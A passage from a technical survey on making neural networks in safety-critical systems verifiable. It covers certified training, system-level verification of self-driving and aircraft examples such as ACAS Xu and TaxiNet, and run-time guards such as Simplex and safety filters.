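If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If the range extends well to both sides of zero, the term is close to +1. For example, a range from 1 to 3 gives −0.999, and a range from −2 to 2 gives +0.995. Training lowers the total, which pushes ranges away from zero. Interval bounds may label a stable ReLU unstable but never label an unstable one stable, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU.

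The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows how this can limit what a network can represent. The sums entering its ReLUs both range from −2 to 2, which gives four cases. Adding 2 to each sum would keep both ReLUs on throughout the input region, and the network would reduce to y = 2x₁ + 4. The verifier would have only one case to check, but the network could represent only a linear function there.

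On MNIST at radius 0.1, the penalty cut the average solving time about thirteenfold, from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, and lowered accuracy from 98.94 to 98.68 percent. Including the time the verifier spends setting up each problem, the total fell only about threefold, from about 16 seconds to 5.5.

The penalty reduced accuracy much more on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At a radius of 8/255, solving time fell from 82.9 to 22.3 seconds and the share of images proved robust rose from 7.1 to 20.3 percent, but accuracy fell from 50.7 to 40.5 percent. Proofs give a lower bound on the share of images on which a network is robust, and attacks give an upper bound. These bounds were 7.1 and 31.3 percent without the penalty, and 20.3 and 22.7 percent with it. The verifier could therefore prove robustness for almost three times as many images with the penalty, but the network may have become less robust.

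### Certified training

*Certified training* optimises provable bounds on a network's outputs as well as its accuracy. Ideally, it would choose the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of the worst-case loss

max L(f_θ(x′), y) over every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

L measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct class y. The usual choice depends only on the margins m_i(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_i(x′), by which the correct class beats each other class i:

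L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x′))), summed over every i ≠ y.

Computing the maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every example at every step. Adversarial training uses the worst x′ that a gradient search finds, which gives a loss at or below the true maximum. Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, shows a handwritten digit for which the search misses the worst case. Gowal's method approaches the maximum from above, using interval bounds:

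1. Propagate intervals through the network, as in the two-ReLU example, starting from the centre x and the radius ε. A layer with weights W and biases b turns an incoming centre c and radius r into Wc + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
2. At the output, subtract the highest possible score of class i from the lowest possible score of the correct class. The result is a lower bound on the margin m_i.
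3. Compute L from these lower bounds.

L falls as the margins grow, so the result is never below the worst-case loss. If all the lower bounds are positive, the network is provably robust at x.

Suppose there are only two classes and the margin on the undisturbed picture is 2. A gradient search brings it down to 0.5, the true minimum is 0.2, and the interval bound is −1. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47, 0.60 and 1.31. Training on the last figure alone produces networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate, because it penalises the network for disturbances that cannot happen. Most current methods therefore mix the two approximations:

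(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

With α = 0.1 the mixture in the example is 0.56, slightly below the true worst case, so it is no longer a guaranteed bound. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because engineers still run a sound verifier on the finished network.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α on a set of small photographs. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy rose. *Certified accuracy*, the share of test images on which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct answer throughout the region, rose at first and then collapsed.

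### Why looser bounds can train better

Researchers have mostly found that looser bounds make better training targets than tighter ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loosest bounds being smoother and more continuous.

The linear bounds of the CROWN family can jump when the weights change slightly, which is a problem for gradient descent because it relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the loss. A common version bounds an undecided ReLU from below with either the flat line 0 or the sloping line z, whichever fits more closely. It uses the flat line for inputs between −1.01 and 1, and the sloping line for inputs between −0.99 and 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower bound at the left end from 0 to about −1.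 The interval bound for the same ReLU is 0 to 1 in both cases.

Training also affects how tight the bounds are. Melis and colleagues cite earlier findings that interval bounds are fairly tight on networks trained with them, but not on networks trained with other bounds.

Loose bounds don't always give better results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several older methods, including CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3 percent standard accuracy and 60.9 percent certified accuracy, compared with 69.2 and 56.0 percent for plain interval training. At 8/255, the best settings gave almost no weight to the tighter bounds by the end of training. De Palma also notes evidence that tighter bounds allow networks to represent more functions, so the difficulty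 of training with them may lie in the optimisation, and researchers may yet overcome it.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The best recent methods start from a "teacher" network that has had only adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a second network, with the same architecture, to reproduce the teacher's internal features while keeping its interval bounds from growing too wide. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the second network to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities instead. In the table, "standard" means accuracy on undisturbed test images.

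| Method | Source | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval training, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
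| AD-CERT's teachers | Melis and colleagues | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |

The zeros in the last row are estimates. Melis and colleagues tried ten images for each teacher with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the verifier proved none of them.

SortNet does not use ReLUs. Its architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change in any input. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no disturbance of size ε can change the prediction, so one run of the network is enough for a proof. SortNet is the best method in the table at 8/255 and one of the worst at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. Kaulen and colleagues find that progress at that radius has stalled. Plain interval training already reached a certified accuracy of 35.0 percent in 2021, less than one point below AD-CERT.

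Small differences between these methods mean little, because retraining the same configuration with a new random seed can shift the result by about half a percentage point. Researchers also commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse in almost every comparison. Each proof is still valid, but the percentages probably overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

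### Counterexample-guided retraining

Engineers can also use the verifier to find faults and then train them away:

1. Verify every required property.
2. For each counterexample, work out what the output should have been.
3. Add the corrected example to the training data, usually with others from the same neighbourhood.
4. Retrain the network and return to step 1.

After retraining, the engineers have to verify every property, including those they have already proved, because each proof applies to only one set of parameters. The two-ReLU network computes y = h₁ + h₂, and the previous section proved that y never exceeds 2. If retraining raises the weight on h₂ from 1 to 1.1, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives y = 2.2, which violates that bound. Retraining usually changes nearly all the weights, not just one.

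This is practical for small networks. The 186 ACAS Xu problems take at most six hours per round at the competition's limit of 116 seconds each. But the rounds may never end, because repairing one fault can create another. Training on counterexamples also doesn't by itself make a network easy to verify. Adversarial training is in effect a fast version of this loop, with a gradient search in place of the verifier. At 2/255, one of De Palma's teacher networks trained this way withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 73 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images. The verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images. Engineers who want the loop to end in a proof therefore have reason to combine it with pruning, a stability penalty or an interval loss.

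Ordinary tests lose much of their value once a network has trained on them, but a proof keeps its value whatever the training data contained because it covers every input in the region.

### Whether the trade is worth making

The main objection to this approach is that a provable network may be less accurate, and therefore less safe. At 2/255, AD-CERT is better than its teacher only in what can be proved about it. It misclassifies 20.8 percent of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 11.3 percent for the teacher, and withstands AutoAttack on 68.4 percent of images, compared with 72.4 percent for the teacher.

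Attacks can miss failures, so the teacher's true robustness might be far lower than 72.4 percent. Suppose that the teacher fails on every image disturbed in the worst way, while AD-CERT fails on 34.9 percent of them, the most that its proofs allow. Even then, AD-CERT makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 13 percent of images are disturbed this way. That might happen under deliberate attack, but it seems unlikely for a camera in ordinary use. However, this comparison counts all errors equally, although some are more dangerous than others.

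How much standard accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be verifiable depends on the task. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 99.25 percent, 0.22 points below its teacher's, and the verifier proves the network robust on 98.5 percent of the test images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the loss is almost 20 points.

The trade is most attractive where a network has a few physical inputs and replaces a function that engineers can already compute, as with ACAS Xu and the cooling-tower controller at CERN. Engineers can use that function to compute the right answer for any input, which gives them unlimited training examples and the correct output for every counterexample. They can use small ReLU networks, divide the operating range, prune heavily and repeat the proofs after each change. Other plausible uses are estimating the remaining life of a component from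 a modest number of sensor readings and reading simple, standardised images such as printed or handwritten digits. Finding pedestrians in a street scene is not a plausible use, because the best methods can certify only about 65 percent of tiny photographs against a change of two brightness levels.

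## The case for verifying the whole system end to end

Certified training cannot yet produce a pedestrian detector with useful guarantees, and even a provably robust detector would not guarantee that the car stops in time. In the 2017 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that engineers may not need a formal specification of the learned component, because they can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. Unlike "recognise a pedestrian", the requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write as a formula, because it involves only positions.

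A system-level property also separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the car brakes anyway. Misjudging a distance by 10 metres hardly matters when a pedestrian is 200 metres away but could be fatal at 50 metres. How long an error lasts matters too. An aircraft that misjudges its position on a runway for one video frame barely moves before the next frame corrects the mistake, whereas a smaller error repeated in every frame can steer it onto the grass. Proofs about a network alone usually concern one output at a time, so they do not distinguish these cases.

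The disadvantage is that engineers again need a model of the environment.

### Five challenges and the proposed answers

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry revised their paper several times. *Toward Verified AI*, the published version, appeared in July 2022 in CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. It keeps the five challenges of the earlier versions and gives three principles for each.

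| Challenge | Why it is hard | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant variable or predict what people will do | Work out which assumptions the system depends on; learn models of human behaviour from data; use probabilities where the data support them |
| Writing the specification | Perception tasks have no formal definition | Specify the whole system first and derive requirements for its components; combine yes/no properties with numerical scores; infer further properties from data |
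| Modelling the learned component | It has a huge number of inputs and parameters | Replace it with a simpler abstraction; generate explanations of its outputs; search over features of the scene instead of pixels |
| Building tools that scale | Systems combine software, physics and people | Divide the proof between components; generate test data at random within set constraints; measure by how much a property holds |
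| Making the design correct from the start | Engineers have no complete method for designing systems with learned components | Train components against a specification; keep learning within a safe envelope; add checks at run time |

The 2017 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* treated an approximate specification of the learned component as enough for testing it. The 2020 version asks engineers to derive constraints on the component's inputs and outputs that guarantee the system property. This is more demanding, but it connects a test of the component to the safety of the car.

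Searching over features of the scene is a much smaller problem than searching over pixels, because a short list can describe the positions of the cars, the weather and the time of day. An engineer can also understand a failure described as "the car fails at dusk" more easily than one described as a pattern of altered pixels. However, the method needs a renderer, a program that turns the description into an image, and the search covers only images that the renderer can produce.

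In conventional software, engineers use contracts to divide a proof between components. Each component must guarantee something about its output whenever its input meets a stated assumption. If every guarantee implies the next component's assumption, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole system. In 2020 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote that no theory of such contracts yet existed for systems with learned components. One obstacle is that nobody can write a complete contract for the perception component. They also asked when combining two sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, makes a system more reliable, given that each meets its specification only under certain assumptions. The second sensor adds little if, for example, fog breaks the assumptions of both.

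### Assumptions that the system can check

In a proposed method called introspective environment modelling, engineers look for a set of assumptions about the environment, A, under which the system satisfies the safety property Φ. They do not try to describe everything that traffic might do. The car monitors these assumptions while driving and takes a mitigating action, such as slowing down, if one fails.

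Ideally, the assumption A is as weak as possible, because a stronger assumption fails more often and would interrupt normal driving. It should also be easy to check with the car's sensors and easy to explain to the human driver, if there is one. These aims conflict. Suppose a car is safe as long as the vehicle in front does not brake harder than 6 m/s². No sensor can establish in advance that it won't, because that depends on what the other driver does next. The assumption that there is no vehicle within 80 metres is much stronger, but a radar can check it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept that engineers may have to use a stronger assumption than necessary so that the car can monitor it.

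The reported successes in extracting such assumptions are limited to very simple cases. The monitor also needs to be reliable. If it uses the same camera and network as the braking system, it will also miss any vehicle that the network misses.

### From stopping distance to a perception requirement

A simple calculation shows how engineers can derive a requirement for a learned component from an end-to-end property. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the controller triggers them and then slow the car at 5 m/s². The car must stop at least 2 metres from the obstacle.

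1. During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
2. While braking, it travels v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.
3. It therefore needs 50 m to stop, or 52 m including the gap.
4. If the sensor and its network may over-read the distance by up to 5 m, a true distance of 52 m can appear as 57 m. The controller must therefore brake when the reading falls to 57 m.

Let d be the true distance and r the reading. The requirement on perception is then

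r ≤ d + 5.

This bound applies only to overestimates of the distance. If the network underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, which may annoy or endanger the drivers behind but does not violate the property. Missing the obstacle entirely is in effect an unlimited overestimate.

The bound also matters only near the braking point. A reading of 200 m at a true distance of 150 m does no harm, as long as the car gets a reading of 57 m or less before the true distance falls below 52 m. If the network produces ten readings a second, the car moves 2 m between them, so the threshold has to rise to 59 m.

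Engineers can use the same calculation to choose a design. At 15 m/s the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m to stop, or 32 m with the gap. If the controller still brakes at 57 m, the car is safe even when the network overestimates the distance by 25 m. Reducing the speed by a quarter allows an error five times as large, and is probably much easier than retraining the network.

The result depends on the assumptions about the car and the road. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at a true distance of 52 m hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, even though its network has met the requirement. Grip is therefore one of the assumptions the car would have to monitor.

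The derivation provides a precise and relevant requirement for the network, but the engineers still have to show that the network meets the bound. They can test this more easily than "recognise a pedestrian", because they can measure the true distance with a laser or read it from a simulator. But proving that the network meets the bound is hardly easier, because a proof would still need a formal description of every image that could show an obstacle at distance d.

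### Closed-loop reachability

In a closed loop, each output of the system affects its next input. A network's estimate leads to a steering command, the command moves the vehicle, and the camera then films a different view. A proof about the system has to follow this cycle through many steps. Closed-loop reachability analysis does so for whole sets of states at a time, where a state might consist of a position, a speed and a heading:

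1. Start with the set of all permitted initial states.
2. Bound the commands that the controller can issue for states in this set.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach by the next step.
4. If this set contains an unsafe state, report a possible violation. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new set.

As in bound propagation, the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, so a reported violation may be spurious. The excess can grow with every step. An analysis of 20 seconds covers only those 20 seconds unless the sets stop growing. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out that no algorithm can always determine whether a system can reach a given state, even for linear hybrid systems, which combine simple continuous motion with switches between modes.

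The analysis suits controllers with a few physical inputs. If the controller uses a camera, step 2 also requires a mathematical model of the image each state would produce, which engineers rarely have.

### Collisions in an early ACAS Xu prototype

The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advisories as a large table, then compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into the 45 networks. Most researchers who studied these networks checked properties of single outputs. For example, one property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft (the intruder) is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still turn the aircraft too late, or command the opposite turn a second later.

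Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. Once a second, the system advises no turn, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn of 3. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

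Bak and Tran worked backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Divide all unsafe states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible advisory, compute exactly which states would have led there from one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states, and discard those for which the networks would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat with the states that are left. If none are left, no encounter can end in that cell. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, there is a path from a normal start to an unsafe state.

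Step 3 would normally require a network verifier, since each cell contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this by changing the system to round the state to a grid before passing it to a network. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so the analysis can run them on each one. This works for networks of any size or architecture, as long as the number of inputs is small. The rounding is a design practice as well as a method of analysis, because a proof applies to the aircraft only if its software does the same rounding.

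The analysis did not prove the system safe. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, also has collisions. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft that carries the system, they proved the rounded version safe.

The ideal conditions make the collisions more convincing, because an intruder flying straight at a constant speed is not unusual and a collision-avoidance system should at least work when its sensors are perfect. They also weaken the safety proof, since a real system has to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second, the highest speed considered, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than a second, so it could pass through between two checks. Bak and Tran note that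 established methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks. Their result concerns an early prototype and does not show that later versions are unsafe.

### Falsification with VerifAI

*Falsification* is a directed search, usually in simulation, for runs that violate a property. It needs no equations for the network or the camera, because the simulator only has to run them. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit for this, which works in a loop:

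1. The user defines the scenes to search, often in Scenic, a programming language in which one can write that a car stands somewhere in a lane or that rain falls with a given probability.
2. A sampler chooses one scene.
3. The simulator runs the complete system in that scene, including the network, the controller and the vehicle.
4. A monitor gives the run a score that depends on how far it was from violating the property.
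5. The sampler uses the score to choose the next scene.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of a line. A run in which it strays by at most 1.2 metres scores 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and one in which it strays by 2.5 metres scores −1. Near misses therefore have low positive scores, and the sampler can try similar scenes next. Some samplers ignore the scores, such as one that uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the range more evenly than random choice.

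In one example, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The falsifier could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. It found that when the broken-down car behind the cones was orange, the network did not detect the cones, and the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. This is the dangerous type of error from the braking example, since the controller responds to an undetected cone as it would to an empty road. An engineer testing the network by itself might have found the missed cones but would not have known whether missing them led to a crash.

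Dreossi and colleagues also tested a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. They varied the starting position and angle, as well as the pole's mass and length, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

Like any search for counterexamples, falsification can refute a property but cannot prove it. But if engineers sample runs purely at random and see no failures in 4,000, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.075 percent of such runs fail, provided that future scenes come from the same distribution. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per run in this way would take about three billion runs. If engineers instead steer the sampling toward failures, the share of failing runs does not estimate how often the system would fail in use.

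### TaxiNet, a camera-guided aircraft on the runway

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing films the view ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and a handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

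In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the taxiing system by connecting VerifAI to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team had no hints about where the network might be weak. They varied six features: the aircraft's starting position (two coordinates), its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the aircraft passed if it came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stayed there.

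In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft passed in only 55.2 percent and left the runway in 9.1 percent. Many of the starting positions were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service. But the controller could have steered the aircraft to the line in time from all of them.

By plotting the scores against each feature, the team found several separate faults:

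- The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway if it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a crossing runway hides the markings.
- On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, although the images were bright.

The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images shortly after noon and suspected that it confused the network. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. The aircraft passed every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

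Next, the team retrained the network on the same number of images, taken from the scenes that they had defined for the search.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |

Retraining fixed the problems with the time of day and the clouds but not the one at the crossing runway, so the team retrained it again with more images from that stretch. The better of the two retrained versions still failed about one run in six. Its training images came from the same scene definition and simulator as its test runs, which probably made the tests easier than a new airport would be.

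Fremont and colleagues showed that TaxiNet works with perfect perception, but this does not establish how much error it can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses this question by splitting the proof between components. It replaces detailed analysis of the 24-layer network with generated assumptions, and checks the rest of the system against two safety properties supplied by the industry partner. The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion with a finite number of states. TaxiNet's estimates always fall within the safe range, but they can still be wrong, and the aircraft can then reach an unsafe position. Proving that the network's outputs stay within that range would therefore establish very little about the aircraft's safety.

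### How much depends on the model and the simulator

The main objection to end-to-end verification is that its results are only as good as the model of the environment. The TaxiNet study gives this objection some support. Switching off a single rendering option, shadows, removed one of the faults. Engineers whose simulator did not draw shadows would have obtained better results for the same network and might have discovered the fault only on a real runway. X-Plane also seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 percent. Fremont and colleagues therefore set rain either to zero or to at least 25 percent, so their tests did not cover light rain.

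They did check whether the results depended on the computers used. After their first experiments, they trained their own version of TaxiNet, repeated everything, and got qualitatively the same results. But both rounds used X-Plane, so agreement between them is no evidence that X-Plane resembles a real airport.

A more direct check is to run the same scenarios in a simulator and on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does this with the Apollo driving system and track equipment that includes a pedestrian dummy with moving limbs. Such tests can reveal failures that happen only in simulation, which waste engineers' time, and failures that happen only in reality, which are far more dangerous. Engineers who repeat only the simulated failures on the track will miss most of the dangerous kind, so they should also repeat runs that the car passed in simulation,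 particularly the near misses. A track allows far fewer runs than a simulator, and both can omit something that happens on public roads.

Better data would help but wouldn't remove the difficulty. Wing notes that any description of data the system has yet to receive involves assumptions, which may be the same ones the developers made when they built the learned model. The check would then repeat the developers' mistakes. She suggests validating the description with separate statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for people to inspect and refining it step by step.

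The objection weakens a claim of safety much more than it weakens a counterexample. Engineers can confirm the shadow fault by taxiing an aircraft under supervision on a clear afternoon, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a system has no faults outside the simulator. Falsification is therefore already useful for finding and repairing faults, even with an imperfect simulator, while a high pass rate in simulation is weak evidence that a system is ready for use.

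Verifying the network alone avoids the need for a traffic model, but it doesn't establish whether the car will hit anyone. Any claim about collisions depends on assumptions about the world, and a system-level analysis at least requires engineers to write them down. But Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think it will be difficult, if not impossible, to prove that such systems operate correctly without restrictive assumptions, and that engineers must therefore combine verification at design time with checks at run time. They recommend, for example, the Simplex design, which pairs a complex, unverified component with a simple, verified backup.

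## The case for guarding the network and verifying the guard

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry treat checks at run time as a supplement to verification at design time. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, would rest most of the safety argument on such checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report they last revised in June 2025, argue as follows:

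1. The most critical systems may fail only about once in a billion hours, and nobody can test a system for long enough to observe so low a rate.
2. Engineers therefore need another reason for confidence, and in conventional systems they get it from understanding. They know the hazards, how each critical part works and why the design controls the hazards, and they have checked that the finished system matches the design.
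3. Nobody understands a learned component in this way, because training arrives at its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples.
4. Safety should therefore depend on simpler components that engineers do understand, and these should guard the learned one.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters think careful training, analysis and testing can justify confidence in the learned component itself. Certified training and network verification belong to the trustworthiness perspective. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the same contrast in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI", and want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes.

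Most real designs lie between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the network. Suppose a system is allowed at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. Engineers who don't rely on the network at all might assume that it fails once an hour, so the guard can miss at most one failure in a billion. If they accept evidence that the network fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the guard can miss one in 100,000. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on guards for aircraft and other machines, want some confidence in the main controller even when there is a guard.

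The third step of the argument is weakest for small networks. Verifiers have settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems, for example. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs. But in their longer report they compare such proofs to static analysis, which checks a program for particular kinds of error, rather than to a proof that the program does everything it should. The comparison seems fair for local robustness but less fair for a safety certificate that covers every state of a controller.

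Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, reports the results of using the verifier Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away, as expected, from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers could retrain the network and verify it again. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) instead proposes accepting that a network may still behave unexpectedly and building the system around it so that this behaviour cannot affect safety.

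### The Simplex design

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the Simplex design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The design pairs a complex, unverified controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified backup. A monitor and switch determine which of the two controls the machine.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only needs a verified way of keeping the system safe or making it safe again. It does not have to do the same job as the complex controller. A delivery robot's backup, for example, might just bring the robot to a halt.

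The switch must come while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from the smaller set of states in which the backup can also prevent anything from going wrong later. Take the car from the stopping-distance example, which slows at 5 m/s², but let its brakes act at once. If it is driving straight at a wall at speed v, it can still recover at distance d if

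d ≥ v²/10.

When the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it has not hit anything yet, but it will crash because it needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor that waits for a violation, or even for a state that would look dangerous to a passenger, could easily switch too late.

Ten times a second, the guard does the following:

1. It takes the command that the complex controller proposes.
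2. It calculates the distance and speed at the next check if the car obeys.
3. If the backup could still stop the car from there, the guard passes the command on.
4. Otherwise it applies the brakes now.

Suppose the car is 43 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and a faulty network repeatedly outputs commands to accelerate at 2 m/s². At the next check the car would be 40.99 metres away at 20.2 m/s and would need 40.80 metres to stop, so the guard allows the first command. If it allowed the second, the car would then be 38.96 metres away at 20.4 m/s and would need 41.62 metres to stop. The guard therefore blocks the second command and brakes from 40.99 metres, and the car stops 19 centimetres from the wall.

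The proof that this always works is short. The car starts in a recoverable state, and the guard allows only commands that keep it in one. When the guard blocks a command, the car is still in a recoverable state, so the brakes can stop it in time. The car therefore never reaches the wall.

This proof does not depend on the complex controller, which could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. Retraining a network, by contrast, invalidates every proof about the network itself.

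But the proof does depend on the brakes, the road and the measurements, so engineers add a buffer or have the guard check every state the car might be in.

### Finding the states from which the backup can recover

The formula d ≥ v²/10 was easy to derive because the car moves in a straight line towards a stationary object. For more complicated machines, engineers either compute a recoverable region before the system goes into use or have the guard simulate the backup during operation. Computing the region in advance lets the guard act quickly, but the usual methods scale poorly and may leave out many safe states. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, although Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

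*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derives the switching rule from the proof that the backup is safe. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a safety certificate whose value shows whether the system is inside a region it will never leave under the backup's control. The method estimates how much this value could change before the next check, and switches to the backup if the system might leave the region. The paper applies the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, with a neural network as the complex controller. The guard kept the microgrid safe even when the neural network was under attack.

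The backup does not always need to be proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows an unverified backup, even another neural network, and checks its plans instead. Before the guard accepts a command, the backup must propose a complete escape plan from the state that command would lead to. If the plan passes the check, the guard stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method needs a reliable checker and an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

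Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the guard returns control as soon as the danger has passed, it may switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers. If the guard never returns control, one bad command puts the network out of use for good. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) say in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design leaves the backup in control forever. Their design can return control to the network and retrain it on the commands that the guard rejected.

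### Shields and safety filters

A safety filter does not switch between two controllers. It changes the proposed command by as little as possible. If the network proposes u*, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u*‖² subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0.

Here x is the current state, and a and b come from a model of the machine and a safe region. The constraint limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of this region and becomes stricter as the machine gets closer.

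For the car, let h = d − v²/10 be the distance to spare after an emergency stop. A typical filter requires h to shrink no faster than h metres per second. An acceleration u changes h at a rate of −v − vu/5, so the requirement becomes

u ≤ 5h/v − 5.

At 20 m/s, with a network that asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s², the two designs behave as follows:

| Distance to spare | Simplex | Safety filter |
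|---|---|---|
| 28 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | accelerates at 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | holds its speed |
| 10 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | brakes at 5 m/s² | brakes at 5 m/s² |

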